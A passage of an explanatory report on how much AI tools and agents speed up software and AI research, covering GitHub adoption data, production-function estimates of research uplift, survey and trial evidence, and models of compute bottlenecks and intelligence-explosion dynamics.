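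| Stage | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents | Output with all three, compared with none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +228% | +741% | +658% | 17.3× |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% | +52% | 3.9× |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% | 2.8× |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% | 2.5× |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% | 1.5× |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | none (they cannot publish releases) | 1.3× |

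The last column adds up effects from different groups of developers, so few developers will have experienced exactly these totals. Developers may also adopt a tool when they are about to get busy. To check this, Demirer and colleagues applied the same method to two products without AI. A paid GitHub subscription had no lasting effect on commits, and Docker, a tool for packaging software, raised them by 23 percent. Even if that whole increase came from busy periods, most of the effect of the AI agents would remain.

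The figure for releases, 1.3, is harder to interpret because it covers only developers who had published a release in the weeks before adopting the tool, and it counts releases without measuring their contents. A team that publishes once a month could put twice as much into each version without changing its count. The figure is therefore not an estimate of how much sooner a given project would finish.

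To explain why the gains shrink, Demirer and colleagues modelled each stage as a combination of what the previous stage passes on and the human effort that the new stage requires. Their model depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how well more of one input makes up for a shortage of another. When σ is near 0, extra code is nearly useless without extra people to review it. When it is well above 1, plenty of code can largely make up for the lack of reviewers. If the previous stage delivers A times as much and human effort stays the same, the output of the next stage is multiplied by

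[θ × A^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) ÷ σ

Here θ is the weight of the earlier stage's output, so a 1 percent increase in that output raises the next stage's output by θ percent.

The autocomplete data fit best with θ at 0.75 and σ at 0.25, which makes ρ equal to −3. Autocomplete users wrote 3.28 times as many lines. Putting that into the formula gives 1.54 times as many files. Feeding each result back into the formula then gives 1.30 times as many commits, 1.19 times as many pull requests, 1.13 times as many projects and 1.09 times as many releases. These results are close to the measured effects, except that pull requests rose only 1.11-fold.

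With an elasticity this low, even unlimited code would raise releases by less than 10 percent. As A grows without bound, the multiplier for files approaches 0.25^(−1/3), or 1.59, and the gain shrinks over the remaining four stages. Interactive agents raised releases by 20 percent, probably because they also help with commits and pull requests, so fewer stages depend on unaided people. The calculation also assumes that human effort at the later stages never changes, but a developer who spends less time writing can spend more time reviewing. Demirer and colleagues describe their model as highly stylised.

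Demirer and colleagues also looked for the extra software in app stores. Apple's App Store gained between 30,000 and 50,000 new apps a month from 2023 to early 2025, and about 100,000 in April 2026. But the total number of ratings that each month's new apps received in their first three months did not rise. The share of apps with fewer than 10 ratings rose from about 79 to 86 percent. The researchers could not tell whether the new apps were worse or people had no more time to try them. Some good apps may also need longer to find an audience.

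### From code to research

Research includes a lot of work besides coding, so forecasters have to estimate how much more research a laboratory gets done when it produces more code. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, tried to estimate this for Anthropic in July 2026, starting from the company's report that its typical engineer merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.

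Kwa used production functions, which are formulas that give total output from the quantities of several inputs. The most common is the Cobb-Douglas function:

research output = code^β × everything else^(1 − β)

In this case β is the share of their time that researchers spent coding before they had AI. Kwa set it at 0.5, roughly the median of what people he asked found reasonable, and assumed that AI doesn't help with anything except code. Eight times the code then gives

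8^0.5 × 1^0.5 = √8 = 2.83 times the research output

The Cobb-Douglas function assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1 between code and other work. To try other values, Kwa used the CES function (for "constant elasticity of substitution"):

research output = [β × code^ρ + (1 − β) × everything else^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Kwa's model has the same ρ as the model of Demirer and colleagues, and both are built from CES functions. But Kwa's model lets researchers move their hours to wherever they are most useful. The table shows, for each elasticity, what would have to be true for code output to rise eightfold.

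| Elasticity (σ) | Coding speed per hour | Share of time spent coding | Research output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23× | 17% | 2.75× |
| 1 | 8× | 50% | 2.83× |
| 2 | 4.8× | 83% | 2.91× |
| 3 | 4.2× | 95% | 3.07× |

The answer hardly depends on how well code can replace other work, because two effects offset each other. If code is of little use without other work, researchers will spend less time coding, so they could only have produced eight times as much code if AI made coding extremely fast. That frees many hours for other work. If code is a good replacement for other work, researchers will spend nearly all their time coding. An eightfold increase then requires a much smaller gain per hour, which limits the benefit.

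The offset is almost exact only by coincidence. Writing M for the growth in code output and U for the growth in research output, Kwa showed that for elasticities near 1,

change in ln U ≈ β(1 − β) × [(ln M)² ÷ 2 − ln M] × (σ − 1)

The expression in square brackets is zero when M is e² (about 7.4) and only 0.08 when M is 8. The elasticity would matter a great deal for a larger increase in code. With a 30-fold increase, the same model would give 3.5 times the research output if σ were 0.5 and 8.5 times if σ were 2.

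The share of time spent coding matters more. If it had been a third instead of a half, eight times as much code would give twice as much research (8^(1/3) = 2). If it had been 70 percent, eight times as much code would give 4.3 times as much research.

Kwa's model also gives a reason to think that σ is above 0.25 for a researcher's whole job. At 0.25, an eightfold increase in code would mean that people coded about 270 times faster and spent less than 2 percent of their time on it. The estimate of 0.25 does not contradict this, because it applies to a single stage of production with fixed human effort.

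### What could bring the figure below 2?

If researchers spend half their time coding, their output less than doubles when useful code increases less than fourfold. Kwa considered three ways the true increase in useful code might be below fourfold.

AI may use more lines to do the same thing. In METR's 2025 trial, developers wrote an estimated 1.83 times as many lines per task when they could use AI, with a range of 1.22 to 2.57. Output per person at Anthropic rose to 8 times its old level. Dividing that by 1.83 to adjust for the extra lines leaves 4.4, and √4.4 is 2.1. Kwa doubts that extra lines explain much more of Anthropic's increase than this, because output per person rose from 2.5 to 8 times its old level while AI was already writing most of the code.

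Much of the new code may also be barely useful. Kwa's examples from METR include building a tool to draw the dependencies between a project's tasks, and completely reworking a project's statistics for one check. AI might make people more than 20 times faster at such work, while each piece is worth only 5 to 20 percent as much as ordinary code. His figures already include part of this effect. In a version of the model where AI speeds up routine code more than important code, research output rises to between 2.33 and 2.66 times its original level. If AI code is also 1.83 times as wordy, the range falls to between 1.84 and 2.08.

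Finally, researchers may spend more time coding than is best for their research, perhaps because working with AI is fun. The model assumes they divide their time optimally.

Kwa thinks only very large effects of these kinds would bring the figure below 2. His central estimate is about 2.5, though he notes that colleagues at METR disagree. The GitHub data are a reason for more caution. Interactive agents multiplied lines of code by 8.4, almost the same as at Anthropic, but multiplied commits by only 2.1 and releases by 1.2. Anthropic's researchers work with better models than those developers had, and Anthropic reports that it does not reward people for writing more lines. Even so, most of the GitHub gain in lines of code did not carry through to releases, and Anthropic itself thinks its eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

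Kwa may also have left out AI's effect on the rest of a researcher's work. If AI makes that work 1.3 times faster, the Cobb-Douglas estimate rises from 2.83 to 3.22.

### Four meanings of uplift

AI companies often report the benefit of AI to their staff as "uplift", but they do not always define the word. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, published in April 2026, Ryan Greenblatt distinguishes four possible meanings:

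- **Serial labour acceleration** is how many times faster all employees would have to work, without AI, to be as useful as they are with it. The speed-up covers everything they do, including meetings and thinking.
- **Parallel labour acceleration** is how many times larger the company would have to be, without AI, to be equally productive. The new employees would have the same mix of skills and knowledge as the existing ones.
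- **Current work acceleration** is how many times longer last week's work would have taken without AI.
- **The fraction of work done by AI** is often a share of the lines of code.

One workplace can produce very different numbers. Suppose researchers spend 20 hours a week coding and 20 hours on other work, both before and after they get AI. AI makes them eight times faster at coding, writes 90 percent of the lines and doesn't help with the rest. With the Cobb-Douglas function and a parallel exponent of 0.55, the results are:

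| Measure | Result | How it follows |
|---|---|---|
| Code output | 8× | 20 hours of coding at eight times the speed |
| Parallel labour acceleration | 6.6× | 2.83^(1/0.55) |
| Current work acceleration | 4.5× | (160 + 20) hours of unaided work done in 40 |
| Serial labour acceleration | 2.8× | √8 |
| Fraction of work done by AI | 90% | share of lines |

A company could truthfully report any of these figures. The serial figure is the most useful for estimating calendar time, because it can serve as a speed multiplier for the whole staff. Using 8 or 6.6 instead would make the predicted project time less than half of what it should be. Turning "AI writes 90 percent of the code" into "ten times faster" would produce an even larger error.

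Greenblatt was responding to a survey in Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the document on capabilities and risks that accompanied the model. Technical staff estimated how many times more productive they were than they would be without AI, and the geometric mean was about 4. Greenblatt estimated, with little confidence, that serial labour acceleration at Anthropic was only about 1.55 times, or 1.75 times for research engineering alone. If he became convinced that the serial figure was 4, he would shorten his median forecast for fully automated coding from four years to 1.3.

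Different definitions can explain part of the gap between 4 and 1.55. Anthropic later described a March poll of 130 research staff, probably the same survey, in which the median answer was also about 4. Staff estimated how much they produced on projects they would have been working on anyway, which is closest to current work acceleration. In the example above, a current work acceleration of 4 would mean AI made coding 7 times faster, so serial labour acceleration would be √7, or 2.6. If staff had instead imagined a company four times the size, the serial figure would be 4^0.55, or 2.1. For the serial figure to be as low as 1.55, staff must also have overestimated how much AI helps them, or AI must help less with the most valuable parts of their work.

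Answers to such surveys also vary widely. In Anthropic's earlier survey about Claude Opus 4.6, 16 employees estimated productivity gains ranging from 30 to 700 percent, with a median of 100 percent, according to a reader's comment on LessWrong's copy of *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*.

Epoch AI asked three AI models to estimate how long an experienced engineer without AI would have needed for each accepted change to Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. Among 41 core contributors, 8 percent of working days in the second quarter of 2026 contained work estimated to take more than 24 hours without AI, compared with 2 percent a year earlier. Epoch AI treats these estimates as an upper limit on the time saved, because without AI the engineers would have built less or built it differently. The estimates are also rough, since the highest of the three was 2.5 times the lowest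 for the median change.

### Developers with and without AI

People's estimates of their own speed can be badly wrong. In early 2025, METR ran a trial in which experienced open-source developers were randomly allowed or forbidden to use AI on each task. The developers thought AI had made them about 20 percent faster, according to Kwa, but their tasks took 19 percent longer with it. The 95 percent confidence interval ran from 2 to 39 percent longer.

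That result is out of date because it concerns the tools of February to June 2025. METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported in February that tasks took an estimated 18 percent less time with AI for the returning developers and 4 percent less for the new ones. Both intervals include no effect, ranging from 38 percent less time to 9 percent more for the returning developers and from 15 percent less to 9 percent more for the new ones.

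METR considers these numbers unreliable and probably too low. Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, so the people who expected most from it tended to stay out of the trial. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made this worse. Between 30 and 50 percent of participants said they held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. Some developers worked on something else while an agent was running, which made it hard to measure how long each task took.

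The trial therefore doesn't help much in choosing between 1.55 and 4 for a company like Anthropic, where staff use better models and design their work around them. But it is a good reason to discount what staff say about their own speed. METR is considering shorter, better-paid experiments, in which more people might agree to work without AI.

### Progress at the AI companies

AI companies can also compare the pace of their progress before and after they adopted AI agents. Google DeepMind reported such a comparison in October 2026, when it released Gemini 4 Argon. According to *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site ixbt.com, AI wrote more than 75 percent of the laboratory's production code. The share of pull requests that staff delegated entirely to agents rose from 7.5 percent in April to 11.9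 percent in September, but about 88 percent still needed human work. People were also still essential to choose research directions, design experiments and work out why training had gone wrong.

Google DeepMind found no significant acceleration of its research from start to finish, based largely on a survey of 12 senior staff. Its index of model improvement, which combines 92 tests, had grown by 0.118 points a month since April, compared with 0.091 before. That is 30 percent faster, but the difference was not statistically significant, so the data fit either a real acceleration of 30 percent or no acceleration. Argon scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more investment and computing power.

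The laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, gave AI more credit a few weeks later. He told the Financial Times that model development was faster because of advances in recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to help build its successors, according to Mint's summary of the interview, *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief* (2026). By then Google had released four Gemini 4 models in seven weeks, according to Tamindir's *Google, Kendi Gemini Modelleri İçin Yapay Zeka Kullanmaya Başladı* (2026). The situation may have changed since the October report, which covered only the first of these models. But a company can release models more often without improving them any faster, and the accounts of the interview contain no measurement to compare with the index.

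Anthropic similarly reported in its September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 that AI had not caused a sustained doubling of the pace of AI research, though the company saw early signs of possible acceleration. AI research also depends on computing power for experiments, so it can speed up much less than the staff's own work does.

Anthropic gave an example of gains shrinking on closer inspection in its April report on Mythos Preview. In the first weeks of internal use, staff claimed several times that the model had independently produced a major research contribution. When the company investigated, it found that each contribution was real but smaller than people had thought, or different in kind. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified.

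Scientists in other fields may face a similar delay between having ideas and testing them. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), which draws on conversations with 10 of the lab's researchers and engineers, describes validation as a new bottleneck in science and calls validating AI-generated ideas the biggest question for policymakers and science funders. How much time the extra ideas save will depend on how well scientists, or their AI systems, can tell which ones are likely to be right before testing them.

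## How much faster would AI research go with the same computing power?

Forecasters have studied this problem most closely in AI research. To improve a model, researchers think of a change to its design, training or data. They then train models with and without the change and compare the results. AI workers could supply enormous quantities of ideas and code, but they would still have to run the experiments on a limited number of chips and wait for them to finish.

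### Why experiments set the pace

One researcher in Forethought's interviews described a backlog of experiments already waiting for chips, and doubted that more labour would speed up research enormously. Another listed many promising changes, from network design to the choice of data, but said testing each one would still take computing power.

Experiments also contain steps that must run in order. Training is a long series of small adjustments to a model, each starting from the result of the one before. More chips can shorten each adjustment, up to a point, but they cannot make all the adjustments at once. For a worker at 50 times human speed, waiting for a one-hour run is like a person waiting 50 hours. An eight-hour run is like 400 hours, or ten working weeks. Large training runs can take three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues, and a three-month wait would be like twelve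 and a half years.

Waiting for an experiment to run delays a project only if the worker needs the result to decide what to do next. Suppose a project consists of 100 experiments, each of which depends on the result of the one before. Each takes a person three hours to plan and a computer one hour to run, so the project takes 400 hours. A worker at 50 times human speed cuts the planning from 300 hours to 6, but the runs still take 100, so the project becomes 3.8 times faster. To do better, the worker has to reach the same result with fewer or shorter experiments.

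### Getting more from each experiment

Forethought's interviewers asked the five researchers how much abundant AI labour could save in this way. Most of the answers concern the experimental part of a project:

| Improvement | Researcher 1 | Researcher 2 | Researcher 3 | Researcher 4 | Researcher 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No experiment has bugs | 1.3× | 1.5–2× | 2–5× | 2–5× | 1.05× |
| Better-designed experiments | 1.15× | less than from removing bugs | 2–4× | 2–5× | 1.1–1.15× |
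| Smaller experiments where possible | 1.05× | more than from removing bugs | 10× | "massively" faster | 1.15–1.2× |
| Better allocation of staff and chips | 1.2× | about the same as removing bugs | 10–100× | very little | 1.05× |

The researchers disagreed partly about what counts as a bug. Companies usually find coding errors in small trial runs, so those errors waste little time on large runs. But a researcher may run a correct program and realise only afterwards that it answered the wrong question. If half of a company's experiments failed this way, avoiding the mistake would double what the company learned from the same chips. AI workers could also watch every run and stop the hopeless ones early.

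Researchers could save a lot of computing power by experimenting on smaller models, but the results often don't hold for larger ones. One interviewee pointed out that reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method that made chatbots helpful, works on GPT-3 and GPT-4 but may not improve GPT-1 or GPT-2. A company that had tested it only on the smaller models might have dropped it.

These guesses are rough. Multiplying Researcher 3's four figures together, even at their lowest, gives a 400-fold gain, but Researcher 3 expected overall progress to be only 20 times faster. Some of the gains overlap, since avoiding bugs saves less computing power when experiments are smaller. Davidson and Houlden calculated that the interviewees' direct estimates of the overall speed-up had a geometric mean of about 5, while the interviewees' estimates for separate sources implied a geometric mean of about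 14.

### A formula for labour and computing power

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research combines the two inputs in one formula:

algorithmic progress = labour speed^0.55 × computing power^0.45

Algorithmic progress here means improvement in methods, not gains from training larger models. Each quantity is a multiple of its value without AI assistance, and labour speed is the serial labour acceleration. The exponents add up to 1 because research should go twice as fast if people work twice as fast and have twice the computing power for experiments.

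If labour becomes four times faster and computing power stays the same, the formula gives 4^0.55, or about 2.15. Greenblatt attributes two thirds of AI progress to better algorithms and one third to larger training runs, which faster staff do not affect. Overall progress is therefore

2/3 × 2.15 + 1/3 ≈ 1.75 times as fast

Greenblatt is unsure of the exponents and considers 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible for either input. The choice makes a large difference:

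| Exponents (labour, computing power) | Algorithmic progress with 4× labour | Overall progress with 4× labour | Labour speed needed to double overall progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3, 0.7 | 1.5× | 1.3× | 21× |
| 0.55, 0.45 | 2.15× | 1.75× | 5.3× |
| 0.7, 0.3 | 2.6× | 2.1× | 3.7× |

Anthropic estimated in April 2026 that doubling overall progress would take roughly ten times the uplift it then observed. If that uplift was the fourfold gain its staff reported, doubling progress would take a 40-fold gain, and the exponent on labour would be about 0.25. Greenblatt doubts this is right if Anthropic meant serial labour acceleration, which it may not have.

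Other evidence points to a higher exponent on labour. Davidson and Houlden report that AI researchers interviewed for *AI 2027* guessed their progress would be 40 percent slower with a tenth of the computing power. Greenblatt's exponent of 0.45 on computing power, also a guess, implies 65 percent slower. An exponent of about 0.22 would match the researchers' answer, leaving 0.78 for labour.

The formula also shows why an acceleration could be hard to notice today. Greenblatt estimates serial labour acceleration at Anthropic at 1.55, which would make algorithmic progress 1.27 times as fast and overall progress 1.18 times as fast. Both increases are smaller than the 30 percent change that Google DeepMind could not distinguish from chance. In a May 2026 survey by METR (2026), the median self-reported gain was 3 times for the speed of people's work, but only 1.4 to 2 times for its value. Under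 the formula, the gain in speed would make algorithmic progress 1.8 times as fast, while the gain in value would make it 1.2 to 1.5 times as fast.

Kwa applies the formula to research alone, leaving out the third of progress that comes from larger training runs. By that measure, researchers who are 2.83 times as productive make 1.77 times the progress, and doubling progress takes a 3.5-fold gain in labour instead of a 5.3-fold one. Kwa also points out that AI companies' computing power is tripling every year. That multiplies research input by 3^0.45, or 1.6, each year, as much as making all staff two and a half times faster would.

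AI workers use some of the company's chips. If they take a fifth of its computing power, as Greenblatt and Lifland assume, experiments get 80 percent as much as before, and the formula's result falls by about 10 percent.

### Very large changes

Greenblatt trusts the formula only for changes of less than about 30-fold. Beyond that, it may matter a great deal whether labour can keep making up for a shortage of chips. The formula assumes that it always can, because a large enough workforce produces any amount of progress from a single chip. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* considers a CES function in which it cannot:

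progress = [0.5 × labour^ρ + 0.5 × computing power^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ = −0.2

When computing power stays at 1 and labour grows without limit, the first term approaches zero and progress approaches 0.5^(−5), or 32 times the original pace. The table compares this with a formula that gives labour and computing power each an exponent of 0.5 and puts no upper limit on progress.

| Increase in labour | Progress without a ceiling | Progress with a ceiling of 32× |
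|---|---|---|
| 4× | 2× | 1.9× |
| 30× | 5.5× | 4.1× |
| 1,000× | 32× | 10× |
| 1,000,000× | 1,000× | 24× |

The two formulas differ by about 5 percent at four times the labour, which no measurement of today's companies could detect, but they differ threefold at a thousand times the labour. The ceiling is very sensitive to ρ, falling to 4 if ρ is −0.5 and to 2 if ρ is −1.

### Three imaginary companies

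Greenblatt and Lifland try to get around the lack of data by asking what would happen to a company with much less labour. They compare three companies with the same total computing power but very different amounts of working time.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working time | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Quality of staff | Today's median at a leading AI company | Similar to leading companies after rapid hiring | The world's 100 best |
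| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Chips × years | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |

NormalCorp is a future AI company with human staff. AutomatedCorp is the same company with AI workers who run 50 times as fast. They get 50 years of working time in one calendar year, but the company still has 10 million chips, so they have the computing power of only 200,000 chips for each year of working time.

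Greenblatt and Lifland start from the premise that SlowCorp would achieve much less in its week than NormalCorp in its year, even with the same computing power. They guess that NormalCorp would need at most about a tenth of its year to match SlowCorp. They then argue that AutomatedCorp's advantage over NormalCorp is at least as great as NormalCorp's over SlowCorp, because working time grows 50-fold in both steps, while the workforce grows fivefold from SlowCorp to NormalCorp and 50-fold from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp. They also see no reason why extra labour should stop helping just at today's level. If all this is right, AutomatedCorp should make progress at least 10 times as fast as NormalCorp. Their best guess is about 20 times as fast.

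They concede that the two steps may not be equivalent:

- Each extra worker adds less in a large team. The smaller first step is meant to compensate for this. It matches a parallel exponent of 0.7 for growth from 800 to 4,000 people and 0.3 for growth from 4,000 to 200,000, since 5^0.7 and 50^0.3 are both a little over 3.
- A week may be unusually short for human work, because people need time to get started. SlowCorp could have two weeks instead, but going from a week to a year probably still helps people more than going from one year to 50.
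- A few excellent researchers may matter more than a high average. SlowCorp loses its best people, while AutomatedCorp mainly raises the level of everyone else.
- NormalCorp may have chosen its balance of staff and chips well. A wheat farmer with a hundredth of the usual water loses most of the crop, but a hundred times the usual water hardly helps.

They doubt that the last point makes much difference, because companies can't hire employees who think 50 times faster, however much they would like to. They also imagine aliens whose researchers are 50 times slower than ours. Our present speed would look as extreme to the aliens as AutomatedCorp's looks to us, and the aliens could argue just as confidently that it would bring little benefit.

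One commenter objected that SlowCorp would do badly partly because AI companies have adapted to today's ratio of staff to chips. SlowCorp has 625,000 chips for each researcher and only a week, which is too short for an ordinary large training run. The commenter argued that companies that had always had so little labour would have automated more of their experiments and found ways to finish such runs in a day. The commenter still expected SlowCorp to be slower than NormalCorp, but could not say by how much. The objection weakens the first premise, because the comparison should measure only the effect of having little labour, not the effect of losing it suddenly.

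The comparison also leaves out the waiting time within experiments. Greenblatt and Lifland ask readers to ignore any advantage AutomatedCorp would get from 50 years of sequential computing, and any difficulty SlowCorp would have fitting its runs into a week. Another commenter found this hard, since ten times as many chips generally do not make a training run ten times faster. If sequential steps are the main limit on AI research, we can learn little about that limit by comparing the three companies.

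Their guess of 20 is close to what Greenblatt's formula gives. With a parallel exponent of 0.3, 50 times the speed and 50 times the staff are equivalent to a 160-fold increase in labour speed. The formula then gives 160^0.55, or about 16, before counting the higher quality of the staff. The formula with a ceiling of 32 gives about 7. The thought experiment makes it hard to believe that having more and faster researchers would bring almost no benefit, but it does not show which of these figures is closer to the truth.

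### How many large experiments can a company run?

The most serious disagreement in the comments was about which experiments matter. Greenblatt and Lifland doubt that research works well only within a narrow range of labour and chips, because the computing power available for AI research has grown more than ten-million-fold since 2012. A commenter replied that the true limit may be the number of experiments near the size of the largest training runs, which has not grown in the same way.

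Suppose a company always spends a tenth of its yearly computing power on its largest model. It then has enough for ten experiments of that size a year, whether it owns a thousand chips or ten million. If only experiments of nearly that size give reliable answers, past growth in computing power is no evidence of how research would go with far more labour for each useful experiment.

Another commenter noted that many published ideas worked on small models but failed on large ones, and guessed that companies test new methods with at least 1% of the final run's computing power. Someone in the thread also asked whether anyone could have developed tool use or reasoning models by experimenting only on models as small as GPT-2.

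One reply was that AI researchers could aim for a smaller model. If they planned a training run of 10^25 operations instead of one about a thousand times larger, they would have enough computing power for many experiments close to its full size. They would give up the benefit of the larger run, equivalent to a bit more than four years of algorithmic progress, but might recover it through faster research. The commenter who had raised the objection agreed that this was plausible. Another point in the reply was that a strong version of the objection would imply that all past algorithmic progress is irrelevant to larger models, yet companies still use the transformer, a network design from 2017.

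Statistical evidence has not settled this question. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) fitted two models of labour and computing power to data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024. Chan and colleagues, who cite this work, conclude that better software alone could not keep accelerating AI progress if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. They are unsure whether experiments do have to grow that way. Researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models, and more research might improve the extrapolation.

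For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 AI researchers in August and September 2025. Computing power came up as a limiting factor in 11 interviews and data in 5. People at leading AI companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics were more sceptical of explosive growth. The study does not estimate how much faster research would go.

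### Speed at one moment and progress over a year

Some published estimates of the speed-up give the pace of research at one moment, and others give the progress made over a period. They also differ in their assumptions about computing power.

| Source | Computing power | Estimate | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redwood Research | Same as without AI | 1.75× overall progress from 4× labour | Pace at one moment |
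| Greenblatt and Lifland | Same as without AI | About 20× algorithmic progress | Pace with a workforce of fixed ability |
| Forethought | Grows at its usual rate | 2–20× overall progress | Average over several years' worth of progress |
| Davidson and Houlden | Fixed | 2–32× software progress, median 8× | Pace just after full automation |
| Davidson and Houlden | Fixed | About 60% chance of 3 years' overall progress within a year | Progress over a period |
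| Chan and colleagues | Limits ignored | 10× software progress | Pace about 17 months after full automation |

Forethought's interviewees disagreed about whether the speed-up would grow or shrink. Researcher 1 expected three years' worth of progress to take two years and 30 years' worth to take ten, so the average speed-up would rise from 1.5 to 3. Researcher 4 expected three years' worth to take less than four months but ten years' worth to take three or four years, so the average speed-up would fall from 10 to about 3.

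Progress could accelerate or slow down, because better AI systems speed up research but new ideas get harder to find as the easy ones are used up. Davidson and Houlden represent this balance with r, the number of times software quality doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. Their median estimate is 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6.

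In their model, each doubling of software takes

2^(p × (1/r − 1))

times as long as the one before. Here p is the number of times the pace of research doubles when the number of workers doubles, and its median is 0.3. They assume that software has recently doubled every three months and has provided half of all AI progress, so eight doublings equal one ordinary year of overall progress.

If full automation makes software progress eight times faster, the first doubling takes 11 days. What happens in the rest of the year depends on r:

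- If r stays at 1, software doubles 32 times, and the year brings four ordinary years of progress.
- If r stays at 0.4, each doubling takes 37 percent longer than the last. Software doubles about eight times, and the year brings only one ordinary year of progress.
- If r stays at 1.2, each doubling takes 3.4 percent less time than the last, and the formula gives infinitely many doublings within 11 months.

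The last result is impossible, so Davidson and Houlden make r fall as software approaches its physical limits. They then sample many values for each quantity and estimate about a 60 percent chance that software improvements compress at least three years of overall progress into one year or less, and about a 20 percent chance that they compress at least ten. They don't trust the exact numbers, partly because they had to guess how far software is from its limits.

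Forethought's median estimate is that software progress would be 8 times as fast at the start of full automation. Its interviews implied 10 or 28 times as fast, depending on the question, and a simple formula gave about 15 times (30^0.5 × 30^0.3) for 30 times the speed and 30 times the workers. Forethought chose a lower figure because weaker AI systems will probably have made the easier improvements before full automation.

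The original model behind the *AI 2027* forecast implied that if AI permanently doubled research effort, software would improve twice as fast for ever. In fact, the pace would double at first and then fall back as improvements became harder to find. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), which describes the new version, says that correcting this mistake and lowering the expected help from early AI systems made the forecast date for automated coding about two years later. Including computing power for experiments added about another year.

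The new model separates coding from "research taste", the ability to choose good experiments and learn from them. Once AI has automated coding, experiments limit progress, so further gains in coding matter less and less, but better taste still gets more from each experiment. If only taste were improving, each doubling of AI's contribution to the pace of research would take 20 percent longer than the last in the median case, but less time than the last in 38 percent of simulations. The full model and METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) both include growth in computing power, so their forecasts do not show what would happen with a fixed number of chips. Most simulations in METR's model reach 300 to 3,000 times today's research output by 2035.

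The figure of 10 from Chan and colleagues is the pace of progress at the end of their calculation, relative to today's. The calculation starts with software doubling every 4.5 months, as it does today, and reaches ten times that pace after nine doublings. Those doublings take 17 months, compared with about 40 months at today's pace, so average progress over the period is only 2.4 times as fast as today. The calculation leaves out limits on computing power and data. It also leaves out any immediate jump from adding millions of AI researchers, which would raise the average.

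Training time may also limit progress. By the end of those 17 months, software would double about every two weeks, while a training run might still take three months. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) uses "generation time" to mean the length of one cycle of AI building better AI. If generation time cannot fall below some fixed length, progress can still be very fast, but it cannot become infinite in a finite time, however large each improvement is.

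Companies could shorten the cycle by improving a model after its main training, or by using more efficient methods to train the next model faster instead of making it better. Davidson and Houlden tested the second option by requiring training time to halve whenever the pace of software progress doubled. At their median values, about one software doubling in six went to shortening training. The requirement changed their probabilities by no more than two percentage points, partly because it also allows longer training runs when progress slows.

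## How long would projects take that need physical work?

Cotra forecasts near-light-speed spacecraft or molecular nanotechnology (machines that build products molecule by molecule) within a year or two. Epoch AI divides this forecast into two claims. The first, which it finds quite plausible, is that AI systems doing AI research will soon far surpass human experts. The second is that enough of these systems could build almost anything within a couple of years, which would follow if a shortage of able workers were the main thing holding technology back. But some technologies are much harder to develop than others, so each needs its own estimate.

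### One technology at a time

Epoch AI's method is to define a technology, state assumptions about the AI workers and estimate how long they would take to develop it. The technology could be a probe that lands in another star system, builds copies of itself from local materials and launches them at a large fraction of the speed of light. The forecaster might assume that the AI workers can replace any remote worker and need one H100 chip each. The forecaster then varies these assumptions to see how much the estimate changes.

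The closest precedent for estimating how long physical projects would take with AI labour is exploratory engineering, in which researchers work out a plausible design for a machine long before anyone can build it. Epoch AI wants to add explicit assumptions about AI labour to such designs, and could think of only one public example, Damon Binder's work on solar power. Economists have estimated how AI could affect growth, but we couldn't infer from a hundredfold rise in world output whether anyone could build nanotechnology. Other writers point to fruit flies, whose numbers can double in days, but an AI-run industry may not be able to grow the same way.

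Another objection is that the future is too uncertain for this to work. Epoch AI answers with two successful predictions. In 1903 Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated that liquid-fuelled rockets could reach the speeds needed for space travel, 41 years before a rocket reached space. Arthur C. Clarke described a network of communication satellites about 19 years early. Epoch AI admits that it picked these examples to make its point. The examples are also better evidence that people can predict what is possible than that people can predict how long it will take.

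The objection that nobody can predict what a superintelligent system would do is harder to answer. Epoch AI suggests starting with a workforce we can imagine, such as a billion AI systems as good as the best human experts. If they could build nanotechnology within a few years, smarter systems could too. A forecaster who concludes that they couldn't may have missed a method that a smarter system would find, but would still learn what extra ability an optimistic forecast depends on.

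### What sets a waiting time

In a physical project, the estimate depends heavily on fixed waiting time. How fixed it really is depends on its cause:

| Cause of the wait | Example | How to shorten it |
|---|---|---|
| Nature | Nerve cells grown in a laboratory take one to three months to mature | Find another method, or start before the cells are needed |
| Equipment | A laboratory has too few microscopes to image a whole brain quickly | Buy or build more microscopes |
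| Rules | A regulator has to approve a drug before companies can sell it | Change the rules or hire more reviewers |

Paying more gets a project its equipment sooner only if that equipment already exists. If a project needs thousands of microscopes and factories make a few hundred a year, the factories have to expand first.

### Emulating a human brain

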